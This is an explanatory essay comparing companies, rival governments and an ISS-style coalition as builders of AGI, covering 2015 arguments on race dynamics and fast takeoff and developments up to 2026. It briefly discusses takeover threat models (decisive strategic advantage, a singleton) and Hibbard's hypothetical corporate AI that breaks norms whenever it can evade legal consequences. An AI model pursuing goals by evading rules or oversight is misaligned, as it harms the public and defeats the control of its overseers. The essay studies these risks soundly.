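# Who should build AGI: companies, rival governments or an international coalition on the model of the space station

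## Background: AI development in 2015 and the question of who would reach AGI first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. No one had built it by 2015 or knew who would. That year, some writers on AI risk argued that, if nothing changed, a for-profit company or a state security agency in an arms race would build it, and that several governments should develop it together instead. They used two episodes from the history of spaceflight to illustrate the choice.

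The space race was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union for firsts in space, from Sputnik in 1957 to the Moon landings. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, by the research group Forethought, the United States wanted to win the race and, with it, a wider struggle for hearts and minds. In the AGI debate, the space race stands for rivals who work separately and want to be first. The International Space Station (ISS) is the orbiting laboratory that the space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada built and run. It stands for a joint project, a single effort to develop AGI that several governments fund and oversee.

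### AGI and superintelligence

Writers in 2015 used the term AGI loosely but in much the same sense. Nota (2015), in *AGI Risk and Friendly AI Policy Solutions*, used it to mean a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Eshelman and Derrick (2015), in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines*, an article for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, used "AGI", "human-level intelligence" and "strong AI" interchangeably to mean intelligence equal to that of humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It is the subject of *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which set off much of the debate.

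Definitions of AGI have multiplied since then. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, including human-level performance at most economically valuable work, matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and automating nearly all AI research. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses adapted psychological tests to compare AI systems with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, then a new model, scored 57 percent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets a much more demanding threshold, AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

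The answer to who will reach AGI first depends on how AGI is defined. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, arguing that her company's model writes code about as well as its top engineers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which reports the remark, also points out that many of the definitions come from the companies selling the models. The race may already be over under a generous definition, though it clearly isn't under Forethought's. Participants at a 2025 meeting on competition between the United States and China also complained that the "AGI race" is ill-defined, according to Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025).

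### Why the first developer seemed to matter

If AGI were a product like any other, it would matter little in the long run which laboratory finished it first, since competitors would soon catch up. Bostrom's reason for expecting something different concerns the moment when AI systems take over from human researchers the work of improving AI. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, sets out his model:

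rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. At first nearly all the effort comes from people. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

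How fast the system's intelligence grows depends on how its recalcitrance changes. Suppose that after the crossover the effort put into improving the system is proportional to its intelligence, I, so that intelligence grows at the rate kI/R, where k is a constant and R is the recalcitrance. If R stays constant, growth is exponential, and if R falls, growth is faster still. But if R rises in proportion to I, growth is only linear, even with the feedback. Bostrom judged that recalcitrance would probably hold steady or fall around human level. He therefore expected the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, to last between minutes and a few years, though he did not rule out decades or centuries. The popular blog Wait But Why (2015) brought the fast scenario to a wide audience, describing machines that need years for one step up in intelligence but only hours per step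 once they are a little more intelligent.

A fast takeoff would turn a small lead into a very large one. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) reports that in the historical cases Bostrom cites, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A six-month lead would make little difference in a thirty-year takeoff, but in a one-week takeoff the leader would have a superintelligence while its rival was still short of human level. The leader might then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It might use that advantage to form what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem.

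Everyone else would then have to live with that one project's goals and with whatever precautions it had or had not taken. They also can't assume that a very intelligent system will be benevolent. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. The developers therefore have to get the goals right before the system becomes too powerful to correct.

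If several projects are close to AGI and the first to finish gains most, each comes under pressure to give up safety work for speed. *Superintelligence 28*, from the same reading group, describes this race dynamic as one of Bostrom's main reasons for wanting developers to collaborate. Miles Brundage, who wrote the review, commented there that market competition between firms can produce such races as readily as national security programmes can, and that the AI field was already in one.

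Much of this was disputed from the start, especially the speed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a guest contribution to Grace's post that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. According to Brundage, the economist Robin Hanson saw intelligence as a collection of many good mental modules, with no single place where one project could improve it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that AI research might one day hit a wall of rapidly growing complexity, which in Bostrom's equation would be a steep rise in recalcitrance.

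Grace had doubts too, and she tried to quantify them. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spent about 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its labour. Its next improvement would then arrive 1.0005 times as fast, which is far from the crossover. She also looked at public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little sign of the increase in measures of technical progress. This is a single case, and energy is not software, but it counts against the assumption that a rush of investment when AI is near human level would speed up progress dramatically.

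These objections weaken the case that one project would dominate the world. They weaken the worry about racing less, because it requires only that developers *believe* the first to reach AGI will gain most. AGI's strategic effects also remain an open question. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers, among other questions, whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands.

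### Companies, agencies and money in 2015

To outsiders, Google looked like the company to watch. Eshelman and Derrick listed its recent purchases, including the AI company DeepMind and the robotics firms Boston Dynamics and SCHAFT, and took its hiring of the futurist Ray Kurzweil as a further sign of its direction. They admitted that much less information was available about private work than about public programmes. Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon also took AI seriously enough to join Google in 2016 in an industry partnership on research and ethics, which Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) describes.

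Firms of this size did not need public money. Nota gave the example of Watson, IBM's AI system, which twenty engineers had built in three years on about $3 million of hardware. He put the whole cost in the tens of millions of dollars, against more than $2.5 billion for a new prescription drug. He doubted that research grants on the medical model would be enough to manage the risks of AGI, because a company that failed to win approval could pay for the work itself, but he still recommended public funding for safety research. His doubt may still be justified, but its premise that companies can build AI cheaply is much weaker now. Forethought estimates that, on current trends, the largest single training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. In 2015, though, costs were low, and states were much less involved in AI than they had once been in nuclear weapons or space exploration.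 *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) still draws that contrast.

Governments were also involved in AI development. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had offered prizes for autonomous machines for a decade. In its 2004 Grand Challenge, it offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert, but no vehicle finished. A year later a team from Stanford University did, and won $2 million. By 2014 DARPA was inviting entries to a contest for fully automated systems that analyse software security, and was running another for robots. SCHAFT, a company Google had bought, had the best score in the robot trials of December 2013 and chose to fund itself for the rest of the contest.

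Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay he revised until 2016, called the US government generally slow and incompetent with computers, but made exceptions for DARPA and for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. His view of the NSA was more an impression than a finding, since most of its work is secret. Public spending figures help only a little. The US government spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to Engadget, and the Trump White House later acknowledged additional "substantial classified investments" without saying how much. Conn (2015), in *Pentagon Seeks $12 -$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, compared that request with the $1 billion behind OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory launched the same month. But the Reuters report that Conn quotes refers to war gaming and experimentation in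 general, so the headline is not a reliable indication of what the Pentagon meant to spend on AI.

Regulation of AI barely existed in 2015. Nota found in May of that year that no legislature had acted on the risks of AGI and that politicians took almost no interest in them. The first substantial statement from the White House was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016. It judged it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans across the board within twenty years. For AI in products such as cars and aircraft, it recommended starting from existing safety rules. The subcommittee that wrote it included the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency.

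By 2015 the risks of advanced AI were getting more attention. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book, and Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre under Bostrom, as Brundage records. This was a large sum for a field in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the few groups working on the problem full time, ran on less than $2 million a year. Newspapers published articles explaining why Musk and Gates were wrong, many of which attacked the idea that dangerous AI was imminent, something Bostrom had not claimed. The AI researcher Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, an essay responding to the book, objected instead to what he read as Bostrom's wish for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps even its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers. Eshelman and Derrick asked the Department of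 Defense for a working group.

### Who will build it, who ought to, and whether anyone should

The debate often runs together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Who is *likely* to build AGI is a forecasting question. Budgets, talent, secrecy and law all affect the answer, and events can prove a forecast wrong. Tomasik was answering this question when he gave governments a decent chance of being first.

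Deciding who *ought* to build AGI requires comparing the options. Forethought compares a joint project with an American government project, regulated private companies and an effort led by the United Nations, judging each by how much power it would concentrate, how legitimate it would be and how badly bureaucracy might slow it. Forecasts of who will build AGI matter mainly because they show which options are realistic. Companies will probably get there first, but that does not make them the right people to do it, and an attractive joint project is no use if the governments concerned would never join.

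Another question is whether anyone should build AGI at all. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) separates the question of whether a superintelligent machine is possible from whether humans will build one if it is, and argues for holding back. Someone who agrees with him can accept the whole 2015 forecast and still reject the joint project, since a coalition of governments would also be building AGI.

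Tomasik quotes an anecdote from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. They had answered a question about whether anyone would stop the technology with a view about who should have it. Keep the Future Human, a more recent case against building AGI, objects that this reasoning assumes the state that builds AGI will be able to control it. If that is false, the nationality of the builder matters much less than they supposed.

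## The 2015 argument, premise by premise

The case for a joint project circulated in 2015 in blog posts, magazine articles and discussion threads. Different writers supplied different steps of it, and several who accepted the early steps rejected the conclusion. In full, it runs:

1. Building AGI takes resources that few organisations have.
2. The organisations with both the resources and a motive are profit-seeking companies and state security agencies.
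3. Each of them expects whoever finishes first to gain far more than anyone else.
4. A contest of that kind rewards haste and secrecy.
5. So a coalition of countries should build AGI together, as they built the ISS, and should not repeat the space race.

The first four steps are forecasts about which organisations will have the money, what they will believe and how they will behave. Events could prove any of these forecasts wrong. The fifth step is a value judgement that doesn't follow from the forecasts alone. Someone could accept all four and still be content with a hasty, secret project if the side they favoured ran it. To show that such a project would be bad as well as likely, the argument has to add that it would be bad for the people outside it. To conclude that a coalition should build AGI, it also has to add that a coalition would do better than the other options, including leaving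 AGI unbuilt. That comparison is partly another forecast, because it depends on how a coalition would behave.

### Few organisations could build AGI

In a blog post in early March 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called on all governments to regulate "superhuman machine intelligence", a threshold closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported the post the same week. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman thought "a group of very smart people with a lot of resources" more likely to build it than a lone inventor in a garage, though he did not rule the latter out.

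He did not estimate its cost. To guess a date, he suggested working out when a machine could match the computation in a human brain. He assumed that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and that its neurons fire five times a second on average, which gives about 500 trillion signals a second. His calculation also points to a weakness in the premise. As computing gets cheaper, more organisations can afford a given amount of it, so a shortage of resources may determine who builds the first AGI but not who builds later ones.

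Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* also predicted that the first superhuman machines would be expensive and use enormous amounts of electricity, because the cost and efficiency of supercomputers were not improving as fast as their computing power. Nota expected much lower barriers. He argued that AGI would take only a design, computing hardware and engineers, whereas a nuclear weapon takes weapons-grade uranium, knowledge of how to refine it and a means of delivery. No government was likely to limit the spread of computing power, he argued, so anyone who knew the design could build the system.

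If he was right, a coalition that finished first would still have to stop everyone else from following, a problem the 2015 argument does not cover.

### Companies or security agencies

Companies were motivated by profit. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) described technology companies as making large bets on the profitability of AI and robotics, and counted "several defense contractors" among the big investors. Defence contractors work for profit and sell to the military, so the two kinds of developer in the argument were never wholly separate.

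Tomasik argued that governments might well build AGI first. He wrote that AI threatens national security, and that the armed forces of powerful countries, unless they are very naive, will not let private research go on indefinitely. He expected that at some point the US military would confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, if it was not already secretly ahead of them. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the state-funded computer network that grew into the internet, as evidence that the US government makes technical breakthroughs when it really tries. Armed forces also wanted robots, and he thought general intelligence could plausibly emerge first in robots because they have to act effectively in the world.

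Tomasik allowed for three ways in which AI might stay private:

- A system might improve so suddenly that no one saw it coming.
- Its developers might stay hidden for long enough, though better government surveillance would make this harder.
- They might move to a country where no one could take the project from them, though other states might prevent this, as they try to deny havens to terrorists.

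His historical examples are all successes, so they are better evidence of what a determined government can do than of how often governments are determined. He also concluded cautiously, writing that it was reasonably likely that governments would ultimately control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google". A close partnership is a much weaker outcome than confiscation, and a company could remain the builder throughout.

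Tomasik also cited Altman's remark that once governments took the matter seriously "they are likely to out-resource any private company", and inferred that governments would probably dominate AI development in the long run. Altman's claim was narrower, because he was comparing resources once governments got serious and did not predict who would finish first. He made the remark in passing, while proposing that companies regularly show regulators what their systems can do without having to reveal how they work. Elsewhere in the post he expected American companies to be involved in some way, and he thought their "huge head start and density of talent" would survive a little regulation.

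In March 2015 Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's candidate for US president in 2016, told readers of Motherboard to forget about a company, a university or a rogue programmer creating superintelligence, an idea he blamed on Hollywood. He argued that a machine able to upgrade itself could change international politics within weeks or even days, so its launch was a matter of the highest national security. That explains why a government would want to build superintelligence, but it doesn't rule out a company building it first, unless the government noticed in time and stepped in.

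So the writers who discussed the question disagreed about who would win, and the second premise is still defensible only because it names both candidates. That makes it a safer forecast but a less useful one, because a regulator might be the remedy for a race between companies, while a race between armies would probably require a treaty.

### What the first to finish expects to gain

Istvan condensed his view of the prize into what he called the "AI Imperative":

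1. Experts think that superintelligent AI is probably possible and that, with enough resources, someone could develop it quickly, perhaps in 10 to 20 years.
2. If people can control it, whoever launches it first will probably always have the strongest one, because they can program it to undermine and control all the others.
3. The government that launches and controls it first will almost certainly lead the most powerful nation in the world.

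He described this as tautological, but it depends heavily on the condition that people can control the machine, which was exactly what worried most of the other writers. The wording also shifts slightly, from "whoever" gets there first in the second step to governments in the third, with no argument to rule out a company.

Shulman and Armstrong, two AI risk researchers who had written about an AI arms race some years earlier, explained more carefully why a lead might matter so much. They expected the advantage to come from the speed of research, as in Bostrom's fast takeoff. A rival a few months behind could then be many generations behind in its weapons, and a gap that large might allow the leader to disarm even a nuclear power safely. They did not expect better drones to give such an advantage, because a country that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons.

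They used the bomb to show that long leads are possible. The first five nuclear powers tested their weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the shortest gap was three years. The early gaps might have been longer without Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain's participation in it. The comparison is suggestive, but they also noted that AI research needs none of the rare materials that nuclear weapons do, which could make the gaps shorter for AI.

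All of this shows what outside writers believed, but the premise is about what the people who would be racing believed. There is little evidence of that from the time. The closest is the West Point discussion that Chalmers described, which was a conversation at a military academy, not a government decision.

Altman also thought that what happened with the first superhuman system would be very important, but he proposed regulation that would leave its developer little to gain from being first. The rules would require the system to do no harm to humanity, to detect any others under development without acting against them, and otherwise to have no effect on the world. Altman conceded that no one knew how to build a system that would obey these rules.

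### Haste and secrecy

Shulman and Armstrong argue that a race leads to haste because an accident with advanced AI would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner. Each competitor therefore has reason to accept more risk than the world as a whole would want, a problem they also modeled formally. In their example of how speed and safety can conflict, more computing power could allow AI systems to run much faster than people or in very large numbers of copies. This would speed up research, but people would no longer be able to supervise it in detail. The lead would tend to go to whoever was most optimistic or most cavalier about the risk.

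Shulman and Armstrong were thinking of states. A reader of their summary asked whether a corporate arms race was also worth considering, which was a fair question because the 2015 argument extends the same reasoning to companies.

The clearest claim about companies is that competition makes them secretive. In October 2015, Hibbard (2015) argued in *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* that competition among organisations would drive progress but also motivate them to keep their work secret. Google, Facebook and Amazon already knew a great deal about hundreds of millions of people, and experts in deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress, were applying it to such data under commercial confidentiality. He feared that people would become vulnerable to systems that knew all about them but that they could barely see. He believed Google was sincere in its slogan "Don't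 be evil", but thought that any organisation with competitors has valid reasons to keep secrets. This implies that better-intentioned managers would not end the secrecy.

Whether secrecy makes AI more dangerous overall is harder to say. Bostrom objected that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, which would slow everyone down, so the net effect was unclear to him. The effect of collaboration is uncertain for the same reason. *Superintelligence 28* lists slower progress among the benefits Bostrom expected from it, since partners have less need to hurry. But partners who pool their discoveries may also move faster than any of them could alone. The argument assumes that reduced pressure would slow progress more than shared knowledge would speed it up, and nobody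 in 2015 had shown that it would.

### From likely to bad

In December 2015, when he and Elon Musk introduced OpenAI, Altman offered a reason why it would be bad for a company to build AGI. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he said that OpenAI, unlike "a for-profit company, like a Google", did not have to concentrate on enriching shareholders. The implied premise is that a company owes its profits to a few people, and that AGI matters too much to everyone else to serve those few. A commenter in a web discussion that February, *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), argued more generally that economics overrides ethics at each stage of building tools, so people should ask who is making each piece and for what purpose.

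Hibbard described how this might go wrong in a company that meant no harm. He imagined a corporation called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion they can talk to. Its central server learns a model of human society so detailed that no person can understand it. The chief executive can't weigh options too complex for a person to understand, so tells the server to maximise profits. Most people would balance such an order against norms like "do not steal". The server would follow those norms only as far as breaking them cost money, and would break them if it found a way around the legal consequences.

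The danger of an AGI that pursues profit is a good reason to worry about a company having one. But getting the goals right is a problem for every developer, and profit is only one example of a bad goal. An instruction to protect the nation, or one that a committee of governments had agreed on, could end as badly.

Some people also thought that self-interest would keep companies careful. Nota did not believe that any company would see an advantage in creating an intelligence that threatened humanity, and he expected companies to build safe systems if researchers gave them the means. Brundage, replying to Bostrom in *Superintelligence 28*, suggested that customers might reward ethical firms, which would then invest in safety partly for their own benefit. Neither point answers the worry about racing, because a firm that wants to be safe can still fear coming second.

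The case against security agencies is more familiar. Tomasik feared that governments would fail to see the risks or would use AI and robots for totalitarian purposes, and he expected international hostility to make both more likely. He also thought this hostility would narrow the range of people whose interests the system served. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Tomasik doubted that a country in a cold war would agree to include its enemy's wishes.

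Tomasik and the Edge essay disagreed about which kind of developer was worse. The essay called corporations sociopaths but credited them with making useful products and mostly obeying the law. It argued that a government with a superintelligence would be "much more hazardous", because governments make their own laws and even the best have resorted to torture when they thought their survival was at stake. This argument concerned the harm a single owner could do, while Tomasik focused on how many parties would have to agree. He thought a race between governments could easily be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, because a dozen firms might be unable to coordinate. The essay's argument also gives a reason to distrust the joint project, since its members would be governments with the same power to write their own rules.

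Istvan's article shows how much depends on the missing judgement. He expected a winner-takes-all arms race, much like the one in the 2015 argument, and concluded that America should win it. He wanted AI "to belong exclusively to America", though he hoped to share its non-military benefits with the world. He feared a superintelligence in the hands of North Korea, Iran or Russia. A Russian reader could use the same reasoning to conclude that Russia should win. The reasoning is also weak on its own terms, because if haste leads to a system that no one can control, that system will harm Americans along with everyone else.

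### Why a coalition, and why early

Bostrom made the fullest positive case for working together. As *Superintelligence 28* summarises it, collaboration should bring more safety, less damage from conflict over the race and fairer outcomes, along with the slower progress and shared safety research already mentioned. He also thought a fair division might be easier to agree on than people expect, because extra resources are worth less to someone who already has plenty.

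If two rivals each have an even chance of winning everything and returns diminish, both are better off with a guaranteed half. But a rival who is 90 percent sure of winning may well refuse an equal split. This is why Bostrom wanted collaboration to start early, while no one knows who stands to gain most from it. One difficulty he saw is that returns may diminish less in future, for instance if money can buy extra years of life and not just more entertainment. Another is that few governments think the subject important enough to bargain over in the early years, when a bargain would be easiest to strike.

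He therefore suggested a more modest "common good principle" for the time being, under which anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for everyone's benefit and be guided by moral ideals that most people hold. A company could adopt this principle without a coalition, and OpenAI's founders announced a similar aim in December 2015, without governments. They did not want one dominant project either. In the interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman wanted everyone to have access to AI, with no single system towering over all people. Hibbard disagreed, despite his somewhat libertarian instincts. He thought that competition among powerful AI systems might endanger people and that safety rules for competing systems would be hard to enforce.

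One reader of *Superintelligence 28* thought that everybody would support the principle until somebody gained an advantage, and that only a collaboration too closely intertwined for any party to cheat would last. That is a better argument for a joint project than the principle itself. Another reader, a software developer, objected that the best software comes from small teams who know each other well, share a language and work in one office. An international effort sounded to him like a project that would run late, go over budget and deliver buggy software.

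A joint project might not end the secrecy either. Bostrom thought it might warrant almost unachievable levels of security, including near-complete isolation from the world. The partners would keep fewer secrets from each other, but the public Hibbard wanted to protect would see no more of the work than it saw of Google's. Brundage added that such a secretive effort makes less sense if building AI turns out to be a long, incremental process.

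Others favoured forms of cooperation other than a shared laboratory. Nota recommended an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Tomasik listed stronger international institutions, better treaties, better ways to check compliance and less nationalism. He was not especially hopeful, citing the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a military technology that it wanted and was able to pursue at the time. He also wondered whether to write about the subject, since warning of an arms race might prompt governments to start one. He decided that the basic idea was already too well known to contain, and that governments would be less likely to panic if they considered the problem decades ahead.

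In Motherboard, Istvan saw four alternatives: a worldwide ban, an American victory, a broad international consortium, or a single world government that would build the machine for everyone. He thought the benefits were too attractive for people and companies to accept a ban. He gave the consortium little chance while Russia and China pursued their own policies, because he saw superintelligence as a matter of military power, not of teamwork on a space station. That left an arms race, and he guessed that the American military would spend trillions of dollars on it within ten years.

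Istvan found world government the most appealing option, and Tomasik also thought that global governance would probably be ideal in the long run. In the meantime, Tomasik wanted to reduce hostility between countries and make agreements easier to verify. Istvan, however, expected superintelligence within 10 to 20 years, which he thought was too soon for nations to put aside their pride and unite, and he wanted his own country to build it first.

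## Companies or governments: how the forecast has fared

The ten years in Istvan's forecast ended in March 2025, and so far companies have done the building. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the most capable models, and companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot train the strongest Chinese ones. No government has shown a model that competes with theirs. Under a strict definition of AGI, a government could still build it first, but it would start far behind.

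### Who owns the computers and who pays for them

Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early AI supercomputers, such as Summit in the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. Companies then expanded much faster, raising their share of the world's AI computing capacity from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Using data on who acquired the chips, Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI computing power by the end of 2025.

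Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company xAI, plan as much as $828 billion of capital spending in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion. The total approaches the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year.

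The laboratories that train the models also raise their own money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November from its stock-market listing and private share sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). These sums can't simply be added to the $828 billion, because much of the same money circulates between the laboratories and their suppliers. In February 2026, for example, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The laboratories, in turn, spend heavily on cloud computing and chips.

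Figures for government are much less precise. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. If that budget is $1 trillion, AI would receive about $10 billion a year, just over 1 percent of what the five companies plan to spend. The comparison is rough because the estimate may omit secret programmes and the companies' data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers. But even if only a tenth of the $828 billion went towards developing the most advanced AI, that would be about eight times the military figure.

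Istvan's guess of trillions in military spending was far too high, since even $10 billion in each of the ten years would have come to only $100 billion. Companies did eventually spend trillions, so he was closer on how much money the technology would attract than on who would supply it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the all-time capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $2 trillion, though that total includes many years of projects that had little to do with AI. The steepest growth also came after Istvan's deadline. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026.

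### OpenAI as a third route

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid both kinds of builder in the 2015 forecast, companies and governments. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit with no need to generate a financial return. Its researchers would publish their work, and the whole world could use any patents it held. The founders expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of their $1 billion in the next few years. The statement gave the public no say in OpenAI's decisions.

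Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, criticised the plan's openness the same month. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a large lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the designs and switch the AI on while Dr. Good is still testing.

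Alexander accepted that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, sharing it stops any one owner from gaining too much power. But he thought the founders were betting on this case without having shown that it was likely, and that the harm they wanted to prevent was much smaller than the one they were risking. He pointed out that people had once been terrified of Microsoft's dominance too, and then Apple and Google overtook it.

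OpenAI later dropped much of the policy he was attacking, keeping its strongest models private and selling access to them. In the essay, he did not anticipate the cost of computers, the problem that changed the organisation most.

By March 2019, OpenAI's leaders had decided to grow much faster than they had planned. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and created a company that could take money from investors. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The company also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit.

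Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in the summer of 2019. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, pointed out how far this was from the idea behind OpenAI's founding less than four years earlier, that giant corporations need not control powerful new technology. By October, Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, had called Microsoft's billion petty cash. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, a speaker explaining OpenAI's structure said it would in a sense be preferable to remain a non-profit until the mission was complete, but that it could not because of the cost of data centres.

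OpenAI removed the profit caps in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a legal duty to advance a stated mission as well as earn money. The reorganisation also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47 percent. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people are responsible for both supervising the business and running it.

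The loss of the caps matters most if OpenAI succeeds. Under the 2019 rules, if AGI had made the company worth far more than the caps allowed investors to take, nearly all the excess would have gone to the non-profit. Now the foundation shares in each gain in proportion to its stake, with a right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The reorganisation therefore gave away part of the public's claim in the scenario the founders had set up OpenAI to prepare for. In a more modest outcome the foundation may do better than before, because ordinary shares are worth something even when profits never reach a cap.

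OpenAI's history is good evidence that an organisation that wants to stay among the leaders without government backing will end up depending on investors. The people who changed its structure said so, and they changed it in steps, each time to raise more money. The history is weaker evidence that OpenAI was bound to compromise its mission, because its leaders chose to compete at the largest scale when they could have stayed a smaller institute that worked on safety or published research. No court settled whether they had betrayed the original purpose. Musk sued, but Eadicicco and Duffy report that the statute of limitations barred his claim and that his lawyer planned to appeal.

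Anthropic took a similar path. Its founders left OpenAI because they feared that it was not on course to develop AI safely, and they quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Five years later the company has about $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and when it listed, protesters accused it of abandoning its safety commitments. This second case of the same pull is not independent of the first, since the founders came from OpenAI and faced the same costs. We can't infer from either case what would happen to a non-profit or a coalition funded by governments, which nobody has tried at this scale.

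### How governments have moved in

Governments have become much more involved since 2015, mostly by using, steering or protecting what companies build. The US programme closest to the old forecast is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump's executive order of November 2025 compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is narrower than that comparison suggests, because the Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and train AI models to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed agreements to work with the department, so even this project relies partly on leading AI companies.

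The *Washington Examiner* reported that on 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House now treats advanced AI partly as a security matter. However, the task force is not a laboratory and has not produced a model.

The clearest sign of a security agency's interest came two months later, in early December, when *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping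 to develop new attacks.

The agency specialises in cryptography, so it may well have known about some of these weaknesses already, though outsiders cannot tell. They do know that the agency considered two companies' work sensitive enough to intervene, and that it asked them to stop. On the 2015 forecast, it might have been expected to take the work over instead.

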